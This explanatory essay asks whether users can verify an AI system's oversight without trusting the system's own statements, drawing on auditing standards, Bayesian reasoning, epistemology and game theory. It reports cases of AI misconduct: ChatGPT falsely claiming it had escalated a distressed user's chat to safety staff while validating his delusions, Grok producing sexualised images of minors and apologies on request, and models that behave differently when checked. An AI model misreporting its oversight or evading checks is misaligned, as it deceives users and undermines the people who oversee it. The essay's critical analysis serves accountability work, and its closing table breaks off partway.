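# Can the governance of a powerful AI system be verified without relying on what the system itself reports?

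## What does it mean to verify that an AI system is governed?

The governance of an AI system consists of the people, bodies and rules that decide what the system may do and can correct or stop it. For the most capable systems, these may include the company that trains and operates it (its developer), a safety team or board inside that company, outside auditors and a government regulator. Most users interact only with the system itself, usually through a chat window, so the easiest way for them to find out who oversees it is to ask it.

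Suppose a user asks an AI system how it is governed. It replies that a seven-person safety board reviews every new version before release, that the board can block a release and did so last spring, and that a national regulator inspects the company each year. The answer is detailed and plausible, but it is correct only if several things are true that the user cannot check from the chat. The board must exist and have seven members, and some law, contract or company rule must let them block a release. They must actually have weighed the cases they were given, and the version they reviewed must be the one now answering the user.

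### Four claims in one sentence

"This AI is governed" is too vague to check as it stands. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, observed that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess using public information. The report called for verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. The claim that an AI is governed can be divided into four of these: that the governing body exists (existence), that it has the power to act (authority), that it exercises that power (use), and that its decisions apply to the system actually running (coverage).

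A law can define an overseer's powers and the systems they cover even when no overseer exists. The European Union's AI Act defines both and relies on national authorities to enforce much of it, but 14 of the 27 member states had named no authority by the relevant deadline, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a comparison of six governance arrangements.

The UK AI Security Institute lacks authority. It tests leading models before release and publishes findings, but it cannot compel a company to disclose anything, require changes to a model or block a release that it considers unsafe. Rost gives it the lowest of his four marks for this. The marks are one analyst's judgement, but the Institute has no legislation behind it, and as of early 2026 Parliament had not passed the bill that might change that. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood,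 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, while oversight mostly involves watching, reviewing and setting policy, and can prevent failures only through control. A user who learns that a government institute "oversees" a model may easily assume that the institute controls it.

Oversight fails in use when a reviewer has every power but exercises no judgement. Manheim and Homewood describe arrangements in which a person approves a decision that the software has in effect already made, which they call a "veneer of human oversight". The person is real, may have the right to refuse, and signs off on the live system, but the outcomes would be the same if approval were automatic.

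Coverage is the easiest of the four to overlook. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that a developer usually runs several models, including internal research versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. A review of the flagship product can therefore be accurate and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company, a problem they call portfolio blindness. Their other example is configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but the company later gives it a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes which users reach which model. In both cases, the board's approval was genuine but concerned a different system from the one in use.

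Financial auditors have long made distinctions like this. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. It separates the assertions in a company's accounts about existence, completeness, and rights and obligations. Proof that a warehouse exists does not prove that the company owns it. In an older text, the PCAOB told auditors to ask both whether an internal control had operated as designed and whether the person performing it had the authority to do so. Work on AI is moving in the same direction. The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, has separate entries for who the overseers are, what authority they hold and what they are responsible for.

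### Channels

A channel is a route by which information reaches an observer, such as a chat window, a log file, a test report or a sensor feed. In-channel evidence is evidence that the AI system writes, selects or could alter before the observer sees it. Out-of-channel evidence reaches the observer by a route that the AI system cannot write to or alter.

Evidence is in-channel if the AI could have altered it, no matter who presents it. A company spokesman who reads out a summary that the AI wrote is presenting in-channel evidence. If the AI tells the user in the chat window that the regulator keeps a public register, and she finds the regulator's site herself on her own phone, the entry she reads there is out-of-channel, even though the AI suggested looking. If the AI instead fetches the entry and pastes it into the chat, it is in-channel, because the AI could have changed or dropped a line.

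Auditors face the same problem with bank statements. A bank sends the statement to the company as an electronic file, and the company passes it to the auditor. Even if the bank is reliable, the company could have changed the file. The PCAOB therefore requires the auditor to find out where the company got the information and how it handled it, and then to test either the information itself for changes or the company's controls over it. This requirement applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Auditors can also avoid this problem through confirmation, which means asking the outside party directly. The PCAOB makes the auditor responsible for choosing the items, sending the requests and receiving the replies, so the answer never passes through the company.

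Under the standard on audit evidence, an auditor also cannot conclude that a control works solely by asking the company's staff. The user at the chat window is worse off than an auditor who can question several employees, because she has only one respondent, and it is the subject of the inquiry. The more likely the system would be to give the same answer if the board did not exist, the less she can learn from that answer.

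Out-of-channel evidence can still be wrong, because the label only rules out interference by the AI. A regulator may forget to update its register, and a log that nobody has touched may lack the relevant fact. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that protecting a record of AI oversight from tampering does not make it truthful, and that a record cannot support a finding that depends on content it lacks. For example, an intact log entry may show that a reviewer clicked "approve" at 14:02 but not what she had read by then, so it helps verify existence but hardly helps verify use.

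### Who controls the channel

Discussions of AI oversight often conflate three situations: the AI controls the channel, the developer controls it, or the developer controls it but has handed the work to the AI.

A chat window is a clear example of a channel that the AI controls. The developer shapes the system through training and instructions, but the AI writes each sentence the user reads. Asking further questions or requesting documents in the same chat only produces more evidence from that channel, so independent evidence has to come from outside it. Inspecting the system's internals may not be enough either. Rost uses the term adversarial opacity for a system that detects when it is being checked and adjusts its behaviour in response. An evaluator who has the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and all its training logs may still be unable to tell how such a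 system will act in ordinary use.

When employees write the policy page or run the tests and report on them without the AI's involvement, the result is out-of-channel. A user who fears that the AI has invented its safety board can check its claim against the developer's published account. But the developer still has an interest in looking well governed. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, note that tobacco companies concealed for about fifty years data showing that their products were harmful. They add that a developer can keep control of an outside review by choosing and paying the reviewers, setting the questions, granting access, and deciding who hears the results. In their view, whoever controls access can in effect veto the whole review. An outside party can check the developer if the developer has given up some of this control. Asking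 the developer for more documents is a weaker remedy, because the developer would still select and interpret them. Rost calls this condition self-referential opacity and finds it in the voluntary safety commitments of the leading AI companies.

Delegation is the hardest case to notice. Suppose a manager signs a quarterly safety report that the AI drafted, after the AI had chosen which incidents to mention and summarised the logs. The evidence is still in-channel, even though the report is on the developer's letterhead. The manager may be entirely honest. She could pass interviews and checks on her incentives, and the auditor could meet every independence rule, while the report is false, because those remedies address deception by the developer. In this case, the auditor needs to trace each statement back to the point where something other than the AI recorded it, and redo a sample of the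 work from there. The PCAOB's rule on forwarded files is a fair model because it directs the auditor to examine how information was handled between its source and the document the auditor receives.

Parts of the audit can also be delegated to AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest AI-powered summaries as one way to let auditors learn from material that is too sensitive to share directly. This would protect trade secrets, and it may be necessary. But if the audited model writes the summaries, the auditor is again relying on in-channel evidence, so the arrangement would need a rule about which model writes them and who runs it.

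### Checking governance and testing abilities

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. A test of a model's abilities is an evaluation. It may show that the model did badly at writing malware, but not who would have stopped the release if it had done well. Strong controls can also keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. This extends to who is responsible for what and what incentives faced the people who wrote the company's documents. They include hardware partly because tests of the public product would miss a large training run that the company never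 announced.

The two jobs also differ in difficulty. Nuclear inspectors count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and Rost notes that they can do so without being as capable as what they inspect. Testers of an AI system's abilities lack that advantage. Their tests can show that an ability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, and their position worsens as the system improves. Checking a board's existence and authority seems closer to nuclear inspection, because a careful clerk could confirm from people and documents whether the board has members and what its charter allows it to do, however capable the AI is. Whether the board uses its authority is harder to check, because minutes record votes but not how much attention members gave them. Checking coverage takes technical work, since somebody has to match the version under review to the version in service. The two jobs are still connected,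 because a board that bases its decisions on test results the model has gamed is using its authority on false information.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) takes the separation further than most by checking an AI agent's actions without trying to govern its reasoning. It argues that human institutions have long handled consequential acts this way, by demanding independently attested evidence at the moment of action. Under the proposal, the agent declares what it intends to do, several parties cryptographically attest that the preconditions hold, a fixed policy determines whether the action may proceed, and a tamper-evident record is kept. Such a check would cover whatever version of the system is running, provided that the action has to pass through it. The proposal leaves open which actions deserve this treatment and what evidence to require, questions that no mechanism answers.

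### From principles to audits

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. The principles were not binding, outsiders could rarely tell whether a company followed them, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was a response to these problems. It began with an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco for people from universities, industry laboratories and civil society. The organisers originally planned to address trust in AI development generally, but narrowed the subject to verifiable claims as they wrote.

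*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* focuses on claims that can be checked against evidence. Someone with access could test the sample claim "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified", but a promise to act in line with society's interests must first be broken into parts. To do this, the paper borrows a method from safety engineering, used in the nuclear and aviation industries, which sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that links them. The paper also defines an AI system to include its hardware and the people and institution directing it, so governance is part of what is being examined. Its ten recommendations include a task force on third-party auditing, standards for audit trails and better security features in AI chips. The paper acknowledges that some important claims cannot be verified and that developers' incentives still have to be aligned with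 the public interest.

Three years later, Anderljung and colleagues described AI governance as partly an information problem and argued that policy decisions must not rely solely on information from developers. By then, Britain had put £100 million into a task force on frontier AI, and 15 companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House that called for outside testing. Their paper cited Enron as a warning. The company's external auditors failed to report a continuing fraud, in part because they were not independent of its management. The paper argued that bad scrutiny can be worse than none because it gives people a false sense of security.

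In January 2026, Brundage and a largely new group of co-authors followed the earlier proposal for a task force with a design for an auditing industry. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements, while AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception. They place the best current practice at AAL-1 and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

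Over the same years, doubt has extended from the developer to the model itself. In 2020 the claims to be verified were the developers', and the danger was that a company would exaggerate how careful it was. The 2026 proposal also has auditors check, from AAL-2 upwards, whether models deliberately underperform in tests. It still grades its levels mainly by how far an audit depends on the company's word, and treats the model's conduct as one more thing to investigate.

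## Why can the AI's own word not settle the question?

Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when the claim is false. If an AI system would tell every user that a safety board oversees it, whether or not the board existed, then its statement is not evidence that the board exists.

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio well above 1 supports the claim, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. When an AI says that someone oversees it, the ratio may well be close to 1, and a user who has only the AI's output cannot tell whether it is higher.

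### A worked example

Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI's oversight is real. She expects the AI to say it is real with probability 0.95 if it is and 0.90 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the AI says the oversight is real, she can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given new evidence, and multiply her starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio. Her new odds are 1.06 to 1, a probability of about 51%.

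She then tries a check that the AI cannot influence, such as ringing the regulator on a number from the government's directory. If real oversight would pass this check with probability 0.9 and sham oversight with probability 0.1, the ratio is 9. If she starts again from 50% and the oversight passes, her probability that it is real rises to 90%.

| Evidence | Probability if oversight is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
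|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI says yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| AI says no | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Outside check passed | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| Outside check failed | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 10% |

These probabilities are illustrative, and how often real systems give false answers is an empirical question. Still, a "no" from the AI would change the user's estimate much more than a "yes", because nearly every system says yes. The result also depends on the user's initial estimate. A user who began at 10% would be at about 10.5% after the AI's yes and at 50% after the outside check.

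The ratio can be close to 1 even if the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. A language model learns much of what it can say about its developer from documents written before its release. If those documents describe a safety board, the model may keep describing the board after the company has dissolved it.

### Asking ten times

Asking the AI the same question repeatedly does not make up for weak evidence. If the user asked ten times, got ten yeses and wrongly treated each as new evidence, she would multiply 1.06 by itself ten times and move from 50% to about 63%. Forty-one yeses would take her past 90%, as far as the outside check did.

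This is a mistake because all ten answers come from the same system. The figure of 0.90 could mean that, of every ten systems without oversight she might be facing, nine would always claim to have it and one would always admit the truth. The first yes rules out the honest one. The other nine will keep saying yes as reliably as a system with real oversight, so every later yes has a ratio of 1 and she stays at 51%.

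Some systems vary their answers from one run to the next, so repeating the question shows how often a given system answers yes. To learn anything about oversight from that rate, the user would have to know how often systems with and without oversight answer yes, for example 95% and 90% of the time. Nobody could measure those rates without first finding out which systems have oversight by some means other than their answers.

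A second outside check, by contrast, can add a lot. If two checks are each as good as the one above and their errors are unrelated, their combined ratio is 81, which would raise her confidence to about 99%. But if two auditors rely on the same file from the company, their errors are related and the second audit adds much less.

### Asking a source about itself

Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI existed. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man was honest by asking him. *Epistemic Circularity*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the man would say yes whether or not he was honest.

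Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, explains precisely what goes wrong. Suppose someone wants to show that eyesight and the other senses are reliable. She collects many beliefs that people formed by looking, such as that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, checks them by looking, and finds that 97% were true. Her argument is epistemically circular, because she must already rely on her senses to accept its premises. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its conclusion, that the senses are reliable, is not among those premises.

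A user who asks an AI about its governance can end up reasoning in a circle. One of the main reasons to believe a powerful AI is that competent people check it and can correct it. If she believes its answer for that reason, she has already assumed the oversight that the answer was meant to establish.

Alston held that such arguments can still justify a belief, provided that a person can be justified in believing what she sees without first showing that her eyesight is reliable. But he thought they cannot "rationally produce conviction" in someone who does not already rely on the source, such as a user who is unsure whether to trust the AI. He later admitted that someone could defend a crystal ball in the same way, since if crystal balls were reliable, their record would show it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* later argued that his view has even worse consequences than he thought.

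Alston also had a reason for leniency that does not apply to AI. He thought the senses were probably a basic source, meaning that any otherwise good argument for their reliability must draw on them. People can check what an AI tells them without relying on the AI, for example by reading a statute or telephoning a board member, so they need not accept a circular argument for believing it.

### Roxanne's fuel gauge

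An example published by Jonathan Vogel in 2000 shows how a circular argument can look like a careful investigation. Roxanne does not know whether her car's fuel gauge is reliable. She sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many days she has a perfect record and infers that the gauge is reliable, though she has never looked in the tank. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. A user does much the same if she asks an AI twenty questions about its safety board, believes each answer, and counts twenty correct answers in its favour.

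Roxanne's later steps are hard to fault. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) supposes that the gauge has five possible readings, so a gauge that gave readings at random would be right ten days in a row only about once in ten million attempts. If Roxanne were entitled to believe each reading, she would have little reason to keep doubting the gauge. Barnett concludes that she went wrong on the first day, when she believed a reading without any reason to think the gauge was reliable.

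In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum objects that Roxanne's inquiry is a no-lose investigation. She knows beforehand that it cannot give her evidence against the gauge, yet she would count it as support if the gauge is reliable. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is the ladies' man he is rumoured to be. The king orders him to tell stories of his conquests, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if he has none. The stories the king hears all happen to be true, but they give him no better reason to believe the rumour, because he would have heard stories in any case. An AI whose developer trained it to reassure users about its oversight would be in the jester's position. In the worked example, the AI's yes was weak evidence of oversight only because one in ten systems without oversight would have said no.

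Ruling out bootstrapping altogether could force us to conclude that nobody knows anything. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that any theory of knowledge permits bootstrapping if it lets people learn from a source before they know that the source is reliable. But if people must always establish reliability first, they need a second source to check the first and a third to check the second, and they soon run out of sources. Some philosophers therefore accept a little circularity, and Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue for restricting this kind of reasoning instead of banning it. The user of an AI doesn't need to settle that dispute, since she can demand independent evidence about the AI and still trust her own senses.

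### Cheap talk

Economists have studied the same problem by asking what a self-interested speaker would say. They call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender and a receiver whose decision, made after hearing the sender's message, affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

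A simple case shows why the messages are so vague. Suppose an AI system knows how much scrutiny it needs, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants to apply exactly that much, and the system would prefer 0.1 less. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the scrutiny applied and the level it wants. If the regulator believed exact reports, a system that needed 0.7 would report 0.6. The regulator would then add 0.1 to every report, the system would lower its reports further, and the regulator could no longer use the exact figures to work out how much scrutiny the system needs.

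A rougher report can still be credible. Suppose the system can say only "low", meaning below 0.7, or "high", meaning above it. The regulator responds with the middle of the interval, 0.35 for "low" and 0.85 for "high". A system that needs exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is halfway between these responses, so it does equally well with either answer. Systems that need less than 0.7 do better by saying "low", and those that need more do better by saying "high", so the regulator can believe both messages. As the gap between what the two sides want grows, the dividing line moves up the scale. Once the gap reaches 0.25, no dividing line works and the message carries no information.

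Crawford and Sobel showed more generally, under some further assumptions, that messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. Cheap talk can therefore inform a user when the AI has no reason to mislead her, for instance if she asks which of two agencies handles complaints and it gains nothing by sending her to the wrong one. It is much less likely to inform her about whether anyone oversees the system, because a system that aims to be trusted wants her trust with or without oversight. If saying yes earned that trust, every such system would say yes, and she could not tell from the answer which ones had oversight. The model assumes that the speaker has aims, which fits a developer writing the system's instructions at least as well as it fits the system.

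A statement is also more credible when making it falsely would harm the speaker. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies senders who can combine cheap talk with a second kind of message, in which misreporting harms the sender. A company's filing to a regulator fits the second kind if the law punishes false statements. An AI's chat reply normally does not, although it could include something the AI could not have made itself, such as a regulator's digital signature.

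### What if the AI is honest?

Developers can train AI systems to be honest. If the training works, 0.90 is far too high an estimate of the chance that a system without oversight would claim to have it, because an honest system that knew it had no oversight would say so.

The arithmetic behind this objection is correct. Let *h* be the probability that the training worked and the AI says yes only when its oversight is real. Suppose that otherwise it always says yes. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then 1/(1 − *h*). If *h* is 0.5, the ratio is 2, and a user who was 50% confident that the oversight is real becomes 67% confident. If *h* is 0.9, the ratio is 10, and her confidence rises to 91%, slightly higher than after the outside check.

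But she needs a reason to put *h* at 0.9, and asking the AI whether it is honest will not give her one. Barnett describes a visitor to an island of knights, who always answer correctly, knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?", and the stranger says yes. Knights and knaves would both say yes, and fools would say yes half the time. If the visitor initially thought the three types equally likely, his confidence that the stranger is a knight rises from 33% to 40%. It rises only because the answer rules out the fools who would have said no, and it does not help him tell a knight from a knave.

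The value of *h* must also be the probability that the honesty training worked in a company without real oversight, because the likelihood ratio depends on what the AI would say if its oversight were not real. Checking that training is one of the jobs of a safety team or an auditor. Suppose the training works 90% of the time when someone competent checks it and 20% of the time when nobody does. An AI without oversight would then say yes with probability 0.8, the ratio would be 1.25, and the user would end at 56%. She could reach 91% only by assuming that somebody had checked the training, which is part of what she wanted to find out.

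Outside researchers could test the AI's honesty and publish the results. If the AI did well, the user would have good reason to give its word more weight, provided the tests covered the version she is using and the AI did not behave differently during them. But her confidence would rest on the researchers' work, which she learned about from a source other than the AI. Barnett's general rule is that a source's word deserves as much confidence as the listener already had reason to place in the source. For example, if a source is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or merely guessing, its answer to a yes-or-no question deserves 75% confidence. He derives this rule for questions where yes and no are equally likely to be correct. A question about the AI's own oversight is less favourable, because a system that gives false answers is more likely to give a false yes than a false no.

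An honest AI can also be wrong about its own governance. It has usually not attended its board's meetings, so what it can say about them comes from its training data and its developer's instructions. If the developer has exaggerated the board's powers, an honest AI will repeat the exaggeration without knowing it is false.

Barnett rejects credulism, the view that people can trust a source without first checking its record, as they do when they ask strangers for directions. He notes that even its supporters seldom allow a listener to conclude that a source is reliable because the source says it is.

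### Cross-questioning

A user can check an AI's account of its governance for contradictions by asking for the names of the board members, the date of their last decision and the rule that lets them block a release, and then asking again in a new conversation. A system that makes up details as it goes along will probably give different names the second time.

Asking different questions works better than repeating one, because an invented account can be more likely than a true one to produce contradictions. Suppose a true account would stay consistent under questioning with probability 0.95 and an invented one with probability 0.6. If the user starts out 50% confident that the account is true, consistent answers would raise her confidence to 61%, while a contradiction would lower it to 11%. A contradiction should lower her trust in the AI's account more than her belief that the board exists,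 since an AI can get details wrong about a real board. But she should no longer count the account as evidence for the board.

Checking an AI's answers for consistency can expose random errors but may miss systematic ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with eyesight. If a person's vision failed at random, she would soon notice that her beliefs conflicted, but if it failed systematically, they might all fit together. An AI that relies on a fixed but false description of its board, perhaps from an old policy page in its training data, makes systematic errors. Its answers could stay consistent under any amount of questioning, in which case an invented account would pass the test as often as a true one. More capable systems may also be better at keeping an invented account consistent, which would make the test weaker for the systems that matter most.

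### The answer as a pointer

An AI's answer is most useful when it names something the user can check without the AI. She has little to check if the AI says only "A regulator inspects my developer." With "The regulator published its inspection report in March, under this reference number," she knows where to look and what would show the statement to be false. If she finds the report on the regulator's own site, it is out-of-channel evidence, even though the AI directed her to it.

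Checking also limits how a speaker can deceive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with older models in which the listener can verify what she hears, so the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. An AI whose every reference will be looked up is close to that situation. It can still choose which references to offer, so it might send the user to a genuine report on a different model, or mention the one inspection that went well and leave out two that did not. The user therefore needs to make some checks that the AI did not suggest. If the AI cannot name anything she could check, that counts modestly against its account, since real oversight usually leaves records that outsiders can ask about.

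Investigators can use an AI's report about its own governance to decide what to check, and the report can count against the system if it contains a contradiction, an admission or a false reference. But it cannot by itself confirm that an overseer exists, has authority over the system now running, and uses that authority. This weakness is not a reason to think the oversight is fake, because a well-governed AI would probably give the same answer.

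## How reliable have AI systems been about their own oversight?

Two recent cases show how inaccurate an AI system's account of its own oversight can be. In May 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT told a distressed user that it had reported their conversation to the company's safety staff, which it could not do. In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for a sexualised image of children and was fixing the fault, although nobody at xAI had said so.

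### Allan Brooks asks ChatGPT to report itself

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about the number pi on May 6, 2025. Over the next three weeks the conversation grew to more than a million words. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had founded a new branch of mathematics and that it could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. Brooks had not finished high school and could not judge the work himself, so he kept asking ChatGPT whether the mathematics was real. His lawyers, Marquez-Garrett, Bergman and colleagues (2025), count more than 50 such requests in their *Amended Complaint* against OpenAI and say that ChatGPT reassured him every time.

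A second chatbot, Google's Gemini, eventually changed Brooks's mind, though not the first time he asked it. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine account of the case, Gemini first replied that he would be a modern Einstein if his theory held up. On May 24 he asked again, framing the question as a neutral hypothetical, and Gemini put the chance that he had made such a discovery at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He spent half an hour pasting replies between Gemini and ChatGPT, and in the end ChatGPT wrote that the discovery was not real.

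Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" and that the conversation "will be logged, reviewed, and taken seriously". In another exchange, it said that his expressions of distress automatically set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered the flag manually. When Brooks wrote, "Prove to me you're self reporting", ChatGPT answered that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". It said the reports had gone to OpenAI's Trust & Safety and Policy teams, and that staff would review the session as a "high-severity incident" involving, among other things, psychological harm and false technical validation. Milton quotes another message: "Someone real is reviewing this because the system saw your suffering".

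When Brooks asked for proof, he received more text from the same source. It named two departments and a severity level, which made it sound like a record from a real system, but the complaint quotes no case number or contact that he could have used to check it.

He also emailed OpenAI's support address himself, to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", and offered full transcripts. Several automated replies arrived before a person answered. In the reply that the complaint quotes, that person wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors and highlights a critical failure in the safeguards". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the case, told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that the responses were largely generic or misdirected. They offered advice on personalisation settings,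 and support did not pass the case to the Trust & Safety team. Both accounts can be true, since a support agent can acknowledge a serious failure without sending the case to anyone who could act on it.

### How Adler established that the reports were fictitious

Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read the whole exchange with Brooks's permission and published his analysis in October 2025. He understood that ChatGPT could not file such reports, but he found its messages "so convincing and so adamant" that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

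Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that ChatGPT also could not tell whether OpenAI's automated systems had flagged a conversation. The claim that it had triggered a human review was false because it could not trigger one. OpenAI does run automated checks, so ChatGPT's claim about an automatic flag could have been true, but only by luck.

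OpenAI's confirmation is still a statement from the developer, which has an interest in how the case looks. It deserves more weight than most company statements because it embarrassed OpenAI and agreed with what a former insider already knew about the product. Much of the complaint has less support so far. OpenAI had filed no defence by March 2026, according to Milton. California courts are now handling the suit together with others, under an order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

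The complaint also relies on ChatGPT's own account. After Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT listed what he had gone through, including skipped meals and calls to national security agencies. The lawyers argue that this list indicates that "the product and OpenAI were aware" of his situation. The list shows that ChatGPT, which kept details from earlier chats, had this information, but not that anyone at OpenAI had read it. A few paragraphs later, the complaint says that ChatGPT made up the details of its reports to staff.

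Better evidence about OpenAI's monitoring comes from a test that Adler ran. He used classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which OpenAI had developed in research with MIT and released publicly. He applied them to one conversation containing more than 200 messages from ChatGPT to Brooks. They marked 83% of the messages as over-validating him, 86% as showing unwavering agreement and 91% as affirming his uniqueness. The results show that OpenAI had a tool capable of detecting the problem, although rates varied between conversations and the test did not measure how many harmless chats the classifiers would flag. Adler criticized the company for not connecting the tool to the rest of its safety process.

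OpenAI told Nolan that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the system responds to people in distress. The statement Nolan quotes does not mention false claims about reports to staff.

OpenAI does have human reviewers, which helped make ChatGPT's story believable. The company's page *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists automated detection, human review and user reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a separate lawsuit alleging that OpenAI deactivated a man's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it. If Brooks had looked up whether OpenAI had a safety team, he would have found that it did. He might then have taken ChatGPT's whole account as confirmed,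 even though he still wouldn't have known what mattered to him, which was whether the team had his case.

### Grok writes an apology on request

Grok answers users publicly on X, Musk's social network. On December 28, 2025, at a user's request, it generated and posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. A text under Grok's name later expressed deep regret, called the incident "a failure in safeguards" and said "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues".

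The text was a reply to a user who had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) compares it with Grok's reply to another request, for "a defiant non-apology". There Grok wrote that the image was "just pixels", that people who could not handle innovation should log off, and that xAI was "revolutionizing tech, not babysitting sensitivities". Other users asked for the apology in the voice of the *Star Wars* character Jar Jar Binks. The apology and the non-apology both reflect what users had asked for, so anyone who took the first as evidence of xAI's position would have to give the second the same weight.

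Many newsrooms reported only the apology. Reuters ran the headline "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images" of minors in minimal clothing, CNBC reported that Grok said it was "urgently fixing" the issue, and Newsweek's headline described Grok as apologising. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, which collected these examples, objects that they would lead readers to think someone at xAI had identified the problem and was dealing with it. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk. Reuters later changed its headline and added to its report.

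Reporters could test the claim about a fix by watching what Grok did. On January 6, WIRED found that Grok had published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The count shows that no effective fix was in place more than a week after the original image, though xAI's engineers may have been working on one. Unlike the apology, the images were the conduct in question, and reporters could count them without believing anything Grok wrote about itself.

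A restriction on image generation followed. The headline of AP News' January 9 report, *Musk's Grok chatbot restricts image generation after global backlash* (2026), still named the chatbot as the party taking action. The restriction doesn't make Grok's earlier apology good evidence, because Grok could have produced the same apology on request even if xAI had planned to change nothing.

### A company statement from the same account

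Six months earlier, Grok had posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI itself appears to have issued the apology that followed, which included the words "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced" and attributed the posts to an update to code upstream of the bot, separate from the language model. NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* attributes these words to the company, although its headline credits Grok. Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology* reports that the official Grok account also posted a statement acknowledging the "inappropriate posts" and promising to retrain the model. The company therefore seems to have made announcements through the same account the chatbot uses to answer users.

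Readers of such an account cannot tell from the style alone whether the company or its chatbot wrote a post. The July apology uses "we", mentions a careful investigation and names a technical cause, but a language model can produce all of that on request. An action that only the company could take is better evidence that the company is speaking. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports one such action in July, when xAI published Grok's revised system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A company could remove most of the doubt by making official statements only from an account that its chatbot cannot post from.

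Even if we knew that xAI wrote the apology, its contents would still be unverified. The Decoder notes that xAI released no detailed documentation of how it actually controls the model. A published prompt shows readers the instructions the company says it gives Grok, but they have to trust the company's claim that the running system uses them.

The table sets the three episodes against the four claims that make up "this AI is governed".

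| Claim | ChatGPT to Brooks, May 2025 | Grok's apology, January 2026 | xAI's apology, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | OpenAI has human reviewers | xAI exists, but no source outside Grok's posts confirmed a review | The company says that it investigated |
| Authority | Reviewers can restore accounts, according to a lawsuit | xAI can change or restrict Grok | xAI can change or restrict Grok |
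| Use | ChatGPT had not started any review | Grok's text was no evidence that anyone was working on a fix | The company says that it removed the faulty code |
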